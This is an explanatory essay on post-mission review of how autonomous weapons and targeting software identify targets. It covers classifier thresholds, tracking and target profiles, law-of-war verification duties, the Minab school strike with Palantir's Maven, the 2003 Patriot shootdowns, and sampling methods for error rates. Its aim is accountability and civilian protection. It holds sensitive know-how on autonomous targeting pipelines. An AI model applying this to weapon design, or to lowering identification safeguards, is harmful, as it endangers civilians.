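# Auditing how weapon systems identify targets after a mission

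## How machines identify targets and what is reviewed after a mission

Some weapons can find and attack a target without a person approving that particular attack. A loitering munition, for instance, is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, searches it with a sensor and dives on whatever matches the description its operators loaded before launch. Other software only proposes targets to officers, who decide whether to attack. In both cases, a machine identifies a target by sorting an object into a class that people have marked for attack. Post-mission review is any later examination of what the system did. Reviewers use the system's records and other evidence, such as imagery of the site or witness accounts.

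Militaries have used weapons that attack on their own for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, surveys current practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The paper describes weapons that mostly attack missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and under human supervision. It also describes a trend towards more kinds of target and looser limits on where such weapons operate. A weapon used among ordinary vehicles and buildings has more things around it that it could mistake for a target.

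### An invented mission

The following mission and its numbers are invented. An armed force launches a loitering munition to search an area of 10 by 10 km for mobile rocket launchers. The munition's software gives each detected vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles a launcher, and the munition attacks vehicles that score 0.80 or more. Before each attack, a supervisor has 15 seconds to abort. The munition finds a vehicle and scores it 0.83. The supervisor does not abort, and the munition hits the vehicle, which turns out to be a lorry carrying irrigation pipes.

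The mistake is understandable because many rocket launchers are army lorries with a rack of tubes on the back, and a load of pipes can look much the same from above.

### From sensor reading to attack

A sensor measures something physical, such as light, heat, movement, shape or a radio emission. A camera's raw data is a stream of images, most of which show fields and roads.

The next step is detection, in which the software picks out the part of an image that may contain an object of interest, usually by drawing a box around it. Detection shows only that something roughly the size of a vehicle is there.

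Classification attaches a label and a score to the box. In a machine-learning system, a network trained on labelled images computes the score. A score of 0.83 for "launcher" is the network's internal measure of how closely the object resembles the launchers in its training images. It can be read as an 83 per cent chance that the object is a launcher only if tests of the system on similar objects in similar conditions found that about 83 in every 100 objects with that score were launchers.

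Tracking links the detections in successive images, so that the system follows one vehicle instead of finding a new one in every frame. A tracked vehicle collects many scores, and the designers must choose whether the system acts on the latest, the highest or some average. The mission log is the time-ordered record of what the system sensed, computed, was told and did. If it holds only a score of 0.83, a reviewer can't tell whether the lorry looked like a launcher for a minute or for one frame. Tracking can also introduce errors when two vehicles pass close together, because the software may transfer the label from one to the other, and the weapon may then hit something the system never classified as a target.

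The system then scores how well the tracked object matches its target profile, the set of sensor features it treats as marking a target, and compares that score with a threshold. The profile may include size, speed or position as well as appearance. A higher threshold can prevent some mistaken attacks, but it can also cause the system to miss real targets. At 0.85 the munition would have spared the lorry, but it would also have missed any real launcher that scored between 0.80 and 0.85, perhaps one half hidden under a tree.

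The last step is the engagement, meaning one attack on one selected target. In the invented mission, the supervisor's 15 seconds fall between the comparison and the strike.

Not every weapon goes through all these steps. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study of the duty to verify targets, examines two real designs. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that listens for radar emissions, compares each with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent before impact, the Harpy breaks off. The Harpy detects a hostile radar signal, which is also what puts the object in the class its operators chose to attack. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb whose software learns from examples what a type of target looks like. Sari imagines a weapon of this sort sent to search an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled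 guns whose positions are unknown. It matches objects by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. The invented munition has this weakness because its camera detects tubes on a lorry, while what makes a rocket launcher a target is that it fires rockets.

In both of Sari's cases, people did much of the identifying before launch. They chose the target category, approved it as lawful, built the profile, set the level of certainty, such as 0.80, and drew the boundary of the search. A review that begins with the strike therefore misses these decisions.

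### Autonomous weapons, decision support and homing munitions

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person acting in those steps. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an operator may watch such a weapon and keep the power to override it, but the weapon does not need the operator's input to work. The invented munition counts as an autonomous weapon system even though it has a supervisor, because the strike goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

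A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide. If the same classifier had run inside one, it would have shown an officer a picture of the lorry with the label "launcher, 0.83", and nothing would have happened until the officer ordered an attack. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two kinds of system by how a false positive, something wrongly identified as a target, leads to harm. An autonomous weapon strikes unless something stops it, whereas decision support leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The reviewer of a decision-support case therefore needs to know what the officer saw and did as well as what the software computed. Militaries reportedly also use such software in planning, long before any weapon is in the air, to draw up target lists by looking for patterns in data about people's behaviour.

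Some munitions home in on a target that a person chose. An anti-radiation missile fired at one known radar steers by that radar's signal, and a person chose the radar before launch. The Harpy also steers by radar signals, but it can search for radars that nobody has located, so Sari counts it as selecting its targets and the missile as merely reaching its own. The ICRC likewise excludes weapons that only lock on to a pre-defined target from its definition. When a munition that homes in on a chosen target hits the wrong thing, either the person chose badly or the seeker drifted off the chosen object. The records needed to tell whether the person chose badly are mostly not in the munition.

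The same equipment can move between categories. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. The manufacturer of the SPICE-250 lets the user's own rules determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target. A reviewer therefore learns little from a weapon's model name and needs a log that shows which mode and rules were in force at the time.

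Orders that name a group of targets raise a further difficulty, because the group may be a particular formation or a category such as "any mobile rocket launcher in this square". In an automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, the chair of the expert group in Geneva explains an understanding that the expert group's working description of an autonomous weapon covers one that picks objects for itself within a category, but not one sent against a particular formation that personnel have themselves identified. States agreed in Geneva that November to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

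### The legal duties

A review refers to the standards of international humanitarian law, also called the law of war. The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The principle of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target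 is a military objective, and an attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

The word "feasible" makes verification a duty of effort, so a destroyed pipe lorry does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. There is no settled standard for how sure the attacker must be. Sari reports that Norway's manual requires that the object be more likely than not a lawful target, that France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and that the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith. None of these standards converts into a classifier score, so setting a threshold of 0.80 does not by itself meet any of them.

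There is also a dispute about when targets must be verified, which affects where a reviewer should look. The ICRC holds that only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful, and that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. On this view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, across its whole area and period of operation, would be lawful. Sari objects that the duty to verify applies to the particular object attacked, and at activation there is no particular object to verify yet. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether an object detected by the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari therefore argues that part of the duty must be carried out after launch, partly through the machine's matching, although the planners remain answerable.

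On the ICRC's reading, the reviewer of the invented mission should check the planning file to see whether anyone asked what else in those 100 square kilometres carries long tubes. The ICRC gives a similar example, in which a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Rocket launchers are an easier case in law, since they are military by nature and do not become civilian when the soldiers get out. But the ICRC would still call it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off. On Sari's reading, the reviewer also needs the sensor data from the last minute, to see how good the match was and whether anything that appeared then should have stopped the attack. Sari's reading seems the better guide for a reviewer,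 because the planning file alone cannot show why the munition struck this lorry.

### Who reviews what

Armed forces review their missions in several ways. The names of these reviews and the boundaries between them vary by force, but they broadly divide as follows.

| Review | Who runs it | What it asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battle damage assessment | Intelligence and targeting staff of the command behind the strike | How badly did the strike damage the target, does the target still function, and does it need another strike? |
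| After-action review | The unit that carried out the mission, often with a facilitator | What did we plan, what happened, why, and what should we do differently? |
| Civilian harm assessment | Staff at a military command; separately, UN bodies and non-governmental groups | Did the operation kill or injure civilians or damage their property, and how much? |
| Legal investigation | Military investigators, police or prosecutors, and sometimes outside courts | Did anyone break the law, who, and with what consequence? |

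The four could report quite different things about the same burnt-out lorry. Battle damage assessment usually starts from the identification and does not set out to test it. An analyst with one overhead image of a wrecked vehicle and a log entry reading "launcher" may well record a destroyed launcher, and the strike is then counted as a success. Blanchard and Bruun note that decision-support systems can feed into battle damage assessments and after-action reports. If the assessing software learned from the same images as the munition, it may repeat the munition's mistake and appear to confirm it.

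An after-action review would probably examine the supervisor's role, because fifteen seconds is a short time to examine an image and the people in the room know what else was on the screen. But units hold these reviews to do better next time, and they tend to protect the discussions from disciplinary use so that people speak openly. The findings may therefore explain a great deal but be of little use for assigning blame.

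A civilian harm assessment has the best chance of discovering the pipes, because it often begins with a report from outside the armed force, such as from the driver's family or a local journalist. It can find that a civilian died without finding that anyone acted unlawfully. A legal investigation decides whether anyone did, and it may accept that the identification was wrong but conclude that everyone involved did what was feasible.

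All four differ from the legal review of a weapon before use, which Article 36 of the same protocol requires of the states that are party to it. In that review, government lawyers work with engineers and test data to decide whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. They consider its normal or expected use, so they assess the kinds of place where it will fly and the kinds of object it will encounter there, rather than a particular lorry. The Geneva experts' December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists legal reviews among the steps to take before deployment but puts the investigation of incidents that may involve violations under accountability.

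A weapon can pass the first review and still cause an incident that calls for the second. If engineers retrain the classifier in response to the pipe lorry case, they change how the munition selects its targets, and on the ICRC's reading the state must review the weapon again.

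## What counts as an error in target identification

A strike hits what it should only if four conditions hold. The object must be the kind of thing the label names. A thing of that kind, in its present use, must be a lawful target. Both must still be true at the moment of the strike, and the weapon must hit that object and not its neighbour. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold, so a reviewer who records only "wrong target" for the pipe lorry has not yet identified what went wrong or what would have prevented it.

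### Five kinds of failure

Misclassification means that the system gives an object the wrong label, as it did with the pipe lorry. The camera images were seconds old, the munition hit the vehicle it had selected, and a real launcher would have been a lawful target. Only the label "launcher" was wrong. To show that the label was wrong, a reviewer needs ground truth, meaning what the object actually was, established independently of the system. The pipes in the wreck or the driver's delivery note would establish this.

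A classifier can also label an object correctly when the object has no military status. Suppose the munition had found a real launcher that a nearby town had set in concrete as a war memorial. The label "launcher" would have been correct, and more training images of launchers would not help, because nothing in the target profile distinguishes a launcher in service from a monument. This problem is rare with launchers but common with things that soldiers and civilians both use, such as pickup trucks and buildings.

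Out-of-date information leads to identifications that were once correct but no longer are. Sari cites an example from the British military manual, in which an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. Reviewers can easily miss this error because an old database entry looks the same as a new one unless someone recorded when the information was gathered and last checked.

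Sometimes the label and the status are both right but the weapon strikes the wrong place. A planner may swap two digits of a grid reference, or the tracking software may transfer a launcher's label to a lorry as one overtakes the other. After a tracking error like this, the log would contain a correct classification of a different vehicle from the one struck.

Finally, an identification may be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the munition destroyed a real launcher, but the classifier had responded to the camouflage net over it, because nearly every launcher in its training images had one. The strike would be a success by every measure of outcome. The fault would show only when the same software was used on farm machinery under a net, or when somebody tested it on launchers without nets.

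These failures overlap, partly because "out of date" describes a cause, while "misclassified" and "in the wrong place" describe results. If the planners chose the search area based on a month-old report that the farmers had fled, the lorry strike is a misclassification that resulted partly from out-of-date information. The reviewer should record both problems because they need different fixes. Retraining the classifier will not stop planners from relying on old reports.

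### When a mistake is also a breach of law

Verification is a duty of effort, so none of these failures is automatically unlawful. An early draft of the rule would have required planners to "ensure" that they had duly identified their targets as military objectives. Sari recounts that the United Kingdom objected to this as an unrealistic absolute obligation, and states settled on "everything feasible". Many of them have since declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. Those circumstances include the danger to troops who would have to check the target in person and competing demands on scarce surveillance aircraft.

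A reviewer must therefore judge conduct on the information reasonably available at the time. The United Kingdom stated this when it ratified the protocol, and in 2019 the appeal judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed on the information available. Conduct is judged this way because a rule can guide people only through what they can know when they act. A rule based on outcomes alone would condemn a careful commander whom the enemy had deceived and clear a reckless one who got lucky.

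"Reasonably available" information includes more than what the planners already had. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct the forces to use the technical means they have. Planners can therefore be at fault for not knowing something. Suppose that, two hours before the invented strike, a surveillance drone had filmed farm workers loading the pipes, and that the film was on a server the planning staff could search in a minute. The reviewer would have to ask why nobody searched. If the film belonged to an ally who did not share it until the next day, it would prove the mistake but could not count against the planners.

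| | Those responsible did everything feasible to verify | They did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The vehicle was a launcher** | Lawful, as far as verification goes | A lucky hit, and possibly a breach |
| **The vehicle was a pipe lorry** | A mistake, but no breach of this duty | A mistake and a breach |

Of these combinations, reviews are least likely to catch the lucky hit, because nobody complains when the target destroyed was a real launcher. Yet the French-language legal scholar Jean-François Quéguiner, whom Sari cites, holds that an attack launched on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction in itself. Using a classifier that responds to camouflage nets does not automatically amount to attacking on mere suspicion, but it would if the users knew that the classifier did this, or could have found out with a test that any competent force would run.

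### What the duty to verify asks of an autonomous weapon

Sari divides verification into four activities. Someone or something must gather information about the prospective target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one that was assessed, which Sari calls individuation. The division helps a reviewer because the failures above occur in different activities. Whoever assesses reliability should catch stale information, and whoever considers legal status should rule out a war memorial. A label that has jumped between vehicles is a failure of individuation.

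In the hypothetical mission, the planners had settled the legal status of rocket launchers before launch, which left the other three activities largely to the munition. Individuation included tracking the chosen vehicle until impact, because a confirmation made a minute earlier is useless if the tracker has since drifted. The duty to verify the target continues until the strike, even if the target is on an approved list. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require planners to keep reassessing listed targets using current intelligence.

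Sari finds nothing in the treaty that reserves verifying targets for people, and asks whether a machine can do it to the standard the law sets for them. But where people could feasibly verify a target themselves, and with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires them to do so, other things being equal, unless the delay would lose a military advantage that clearly outweighs the extra protection. Applied to the pipe lorry, this makes the supervisor's 15 seconds look hard to defend. A loitering munition can circle, so unless the vehicle was about to fire or disappear, watching for another two minutes would have sacrificed little.

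Sari argues that the required level of certainty depends on how much the attacker stands to gain and how much harm a wrong identification would do. A threshold of 0.80 might be acceptable for a weapon that looks for warships on an empty sea, but not for one that looks for lorries among farms.

Under the treaty, an attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, or whether a normally civilian object is in military use, must treat them as civilian. Some lawyers object that this rule presupposes a human mind. Sari replies that a machine gives effect to the rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This works only for doubt that the machine can measure, and a classifier can give a high score to an object unlike anything its designers tested. The lorry scored 0.83, which was too high to make the munition hold fire. A person looking at the same picture might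 have noticed the irrigation ditches beside the road and hesitated.

Verification also affects the other duties. Nobody can estimate the civilian harm from a strike, or weigh it against the military gain, before knowing which object the weapon will hit and what is next to it. If the weapon chooses the object after launch, the weighing has to happen after launch too. Sari describes three ways to do this. The weapon can send its images back to people, which slows the attack. The machine can do the weighing itself, but nearly everyone agrees that current AI systems can't. Or the designers can make the weapon break off the attack at any sign of civilians, which severely limits its uses. A reviewer should find out which arrangement the force chose and whether the log shows that it worked during the mission.

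### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. No autonomous weapon selected the school. The relevant software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help US military staff propose targets and plan strikes. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and asked not to be named.

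The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was less than 100 yards from a naval installation that the Guards still used. Military Times reports that, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separating the school from the installation went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website. The US military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

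One American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the main database planners use to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

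The entry then went into a very fast planning process. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command, which ran the attack, had the Guards' naval arm high on its list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier wars, but the officials told the Los Angeles Times that much of that work now took several minutes.

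Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to rely on understandings that differ from the contract. Another unnamed source said that after the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target.

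Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the staff responsible for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from such a team reviewed the Minab site. The review had become routine but was not compulsory, and the officials did not know whether it would have caught the error. The Decoder notes that it is also unclear whether anyone started an optional procedure for testing the intelligence behind a target.

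### How firm the account is

The evidence for these facts is uneven. Anyone can check the satellite images. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. But the claims about the 2019 remarks, the effect of the compressed planning, the reliance on Maven and the missing civilian-harm review all come from unnamed officials. These claims are consistent with each other, and nobody has published anything that contradicts them, but the officials chose what to disclose and said they were not free to disclose everything.

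The casualty figures differ too. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) says the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156 in early April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. That count includes one teacher's unborn child. In March, Military Times had reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials, and ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) still gave more than 165 in June. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) put the toll at 168 pupils and 14 teachers, which may be a garbled version of the overall figure of 168. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed and probably the best.

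The Pentagon's own report would settle some of this. Investigators began in March, and officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still under way. The Pentagon appears not to have released the report by early December. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days do not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished.

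### What an audit of the software would have missed

On the reported facts, the error at Minab was out-of-date information. The building was correctly located, but the planners targeted it because an old entry still described the school as part of the naval base next door. The missiles seem to have gone where the planners sent them, although early reports that US forces were aiming at the base itself might suggest a wrong location instead.

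An audit confined to Maven's output from that day would have passed the strike as a correct identification. The entry described a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the commanders had asked for targets belonging to the Guards' navy. The software recommended the site, the coordinates matched the entry, and the missiles reached it. The known error was in the data before the software handled them. Nobody has published Maven's logs, so the software may also have had faults.

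To find the fault, the auditor would need the date of the imagery, the history of the database entry and access to the intelligence tool that held the 2019 remarks. The auditor would also have to interview the staff, because their belief that Maven was checking for stale data was probably not recorded in any log. If people skip a check because they think the software performs it, the software is part of the explanation even when every output was what its designers intended. The claim by former officials that humans and not AI are to blame for Minab is therefore too simple.

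The dates also matter for the legal question. Much of the decisive information was reasonably available in the ordinary sense, since the remarks were in an American system, the satellite images were on sale, and the school was online. The thousand targets and the lack of time would be a stronger defence for planners whose force was under attack than for those whose force chose the day and the number of targets itself. UN investigators have since found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, based on conduct as well as the mistake.

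### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Patriot air-defence system misclassified and shot down friendly aircraft twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and so as a threat to the battery's radar. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's inquiry considered this misidentification the immediate cause, but he stressed that several factors had contributed (Caplin, 2004).

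One factor was the target profile. The system compared an object's speed, altitude and angle of descent with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional site, explains that these criteria were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world. A Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The software worked as configured, so the fault lay partly with the people who chose the settings. Reviewers of the pipe lorry case should likewise check whether a profile that amounts to "lorry with tubes" was too broad.

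The other safeguards also failed. Military aircraft carry a device that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio challenge. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the Tornado's device gave no valid answer, probably because of a power fault, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which did not mean that it fired by itself. Vital parts of its communications equipment were still in transit, FlightGlobal reports, so the battery's crew had no proper link to a headquarters that might have known about the Tornado. They saw a missile symbol coming towards them. The aircraft was destroyed about three minutes after the system classified it as a missile.

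*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing procedures and rules of engagement. The identification was wrong even though, by the command's own finding, the crew had followed the rules. An audit would then examine the rules and the training.

On 2 April a Patriot battery made the same kind of mistake with a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, and the pilot died. This battery did have a headquarters to consult. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air-defence coordination centre, which also wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track.

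The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, looked at both cases. It found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same region. The board also admitted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

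An audit of the Patriot's output could have started by comparing the entry "anti-radiation missile" with the wreck of a Tornado. That comparison would have shown that the classification was wrong, and auditors could then have asked about the criteria, the radio device and the missing communications. At Minab, comparing "Revolutionary Guard facility" with a ruined school shows that something was wrong but doesn't trace the error to any step in the software.

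The proposed fixes differ accordingly. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of a Patriot battery's actions, with new displays and training. After Minab, Palantir proposed an additional automatic check on the intelligence. Giving more control to the people approving the Minab strike would have changed little, because the entry in front of them was years out of date. Searching intelligence files would not have helped a Patriot crew that had a missile symbol on its screen and three minutes to act.

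## Estimating error rates from mission records

One destroyed pipe lorry shows that the munition can mistake pipes for rocket tubes, but not how often it does. A commander deciding whether to keep using the weapon needs to know the error rate, and so does a lawyer judging whether a threshold of 0.80 was defensible. To estimate it, reviewers have to count across many missions, and the estimate depends heavily on what they count.

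### Precision, recall and false positive rate

Suppose the invented force flies its munitions for a season. The software detects 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are rocket launchers. The munitions attack 45 of the launchers and 19 other vehicles, including the pipe lorry.

| | Attacked | Not attacked | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other vehicles | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

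Precision is the share of attacked objects that were real targets, here 45 of 64, or about 70 per cent. Recall is the share of real targets that the system attacked, 45 of 50, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system attacked, 19 of 950, or 2 per cent.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 2 per cent false positive rate for a weapon that is meant to attack missile launchers but hits the wrong vehicle in three strikes out of ten. This can happen when other vehicles outnumber launchers by 19 to 1, because wrongly attacking even 2 per cent of them adds up to a large share of all strikes. The weapon's overall accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right, would look even better at 97.6 per cent, but a weapon that never attacked anything would score 95 per cent.

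Precision also depends on how common launchers are where the weapon flies. In a region with only 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, a system with the same recall and false positive rate would hit 9 launchers and about 20 other vehicles, so its precision would fall to 31 per cent. Recall and the false positive rate usually vary less between regions, though they also shift if the new region has more lorries that carry pipes.

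### What the strikes alone leave out

A team that examines only the 64 strikes can calculate precision but not recall or the false positive rate, because the strike files don't include the 5 missed launchers or the 931 spared vehicles. The munition therefore has to log the detections it rejected, with their images and scores. Because a loitering munition destroys itself on impact, it must transmit that log before it dives.

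Even a complete log of detections omits launchers the software missed. If it missed another 10 under trees, the true recall was 45 of 60, or 75 per cent. Somebody would have to search the raw footage, or compare it with other intelligence, to find them.

Wrong strikes can also go unnoticed. Suppose reviewers recognise only 10 of the 19, because the other 9 vehicles burned beyond recognition and were logged as launchers. They would then count 54 correct strikes out of 64, a precision of 84 per cent. Overlooking wrong strikes always raises the measured precision, so a careless review makes the weapon look better.

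The force can correct for this without visiting every site. It randomly picks 18 of the 54 strikes that the desk review passed and sends people to inspect the sites. If they find that 3 of the 18 hit lorries, the best estimate for all 54 is 9, which brings the total back to 19 wrong strikes. Because the sample is small, the true number among the 54 could plausibly be anything from 3 to 20.

### How many cases to check

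A reviewer who checks 300 randomly chosen strikes and finds no errors can say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of all strikes were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of that size would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. When a sample contains no errors, reviewers can approximate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of strikes checked. After 30 strikes with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

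The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Even a 1 per cent error rate across that many strikes would mean 135 wrong ones.

The calculation also assumes that the check would catch any error. If reviewers recognise only about half of wrong strikes, as in the invented season, 300 checks that find no error are consistent with a true rate of nearly 2 per cent. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, once claimed that more than 100 strikes there since 2017 had killed no civilians. On the same day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, Amnesty International alleged that five of the strikes had killed 14. The command later admitted that a strike in April 2018 had killed a woman and a child, as Somaliland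 Current reported. Civilian deaths are not the same as wrong identifications, but the count of zero had depended on the command's own way of checking.

The sample must also be random, meaning that every strike has a known chance of selection. Reviewers who look only at strikes that drew complaints will find many errors and overstate the rate. Those who choose strikes with good footage will probably understate it, since smoke, trees and bad light make both filming and identification harder. An error rate from 300 strikes over one desert in one week is a poor guide to the rate over farmland, where errors have different causes. Similarly, 900 video frames of one lorry count as only one test of the classifier.

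The invented force has only 64 strikes and should check them all. It needs to sample the 936 rejected detections, but a simple random sample would work badly. If reviewers drew 100 of them, there would be a 57 per cent chance that the sample contained none of the 5 missed launchers. Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and samples some more heavily than others. Suppose 80 of the rejected vehicles scored between 0.60 and 0.80, just below the threshold for an attack. Reviewers could check all 80, where missed launchers are most likely to be, and a random sample of 100 from the remaining 856. Each launcher found in the second group would add 8.56 to the estimated total, because reviewers would have checked only about one vehicle in nine. The estimate would therefore depend heavily on chance. But if reviewers skipped that group, the force would have to assume that the software never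 gives a real launcher a low score.

### Checking without knowing the system's answer

Reviewers who know that the system labelled an object a launcher tend to see a launcher. The remedy is blind relabelling, in which independent reviewers receive the pre-strike images without the system's label or score and without knowing whether an attack followed. The images from the 64 strikes have to be mixed with images of vehicles the system rejected, or the reviewers will soon guess that the system classified every object they see as a launcher. The force should also include images of vehicles that its own people have identified on the ground. If the reviewers call 3 of 20 known lorries launchers, the force has some evidence of the reviewers' own error rate.

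Having two reviewers label each image shows how much the labels depend on the reviewer, but raw agreement is misleading when targets are rare. Two reviewers who each label a random tenth of the images as launchers will agree 82 per cent of the time, mostly on "not a launcher". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the largest value it could have. If the two reviewers actually agree on 91 per cent of images, kappa is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

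Reviewing footage again after a strike can change the result considerably. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, the journalist Azmat Khan (2021) describes a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015. American forces had watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took for an Islamic State (ISIS) fighting position. Analysts in Qatar later reviewed 17 minutes of grainy footage on a 62-inch television and concluded that the object was a child. The check was not blind, because they knew they were reviewing a strike, but they had more time and a better screen.

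Relabelling the footage cannot establish ground truth, however many reviewers take part, because they may all make the same mistake. Two careful reviewers might both label a lorry carrying pipes as a launcher. Their agreement would suggest that the supervisor could not have spotted the mistake from those images, even with unlimited time, but evidence of what the vehicle was has to come from outside the footage.

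### Desk reviews against site visits

Khan's investigation for the New York Times is the best real-world test of how much desk reviews miss. The newspaper used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 American assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had accepted 216 of these reports as "credible", meaning the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 accepted cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the accepted cases, they found the exact place of impact and people who had survived or witnessed the strike.

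According to the Pentagon's records, misidentification played a part in 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

The two percentages have slightly different bases. The 4 per cent appears to cover only accepted cases, while the visited sites included rejected ones and were limited to places reporters could reach. The sample is also small. Even if the 17 per cent is based on all 96 or so visited sites, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 11 to 25 per cent. Still, these limitations do not easily explain the gap. Lawrence Lewis and a colleague had predicted it in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study, writing that with so few troops on the ground, one should expect military reports to undercount misidentifications systematically.

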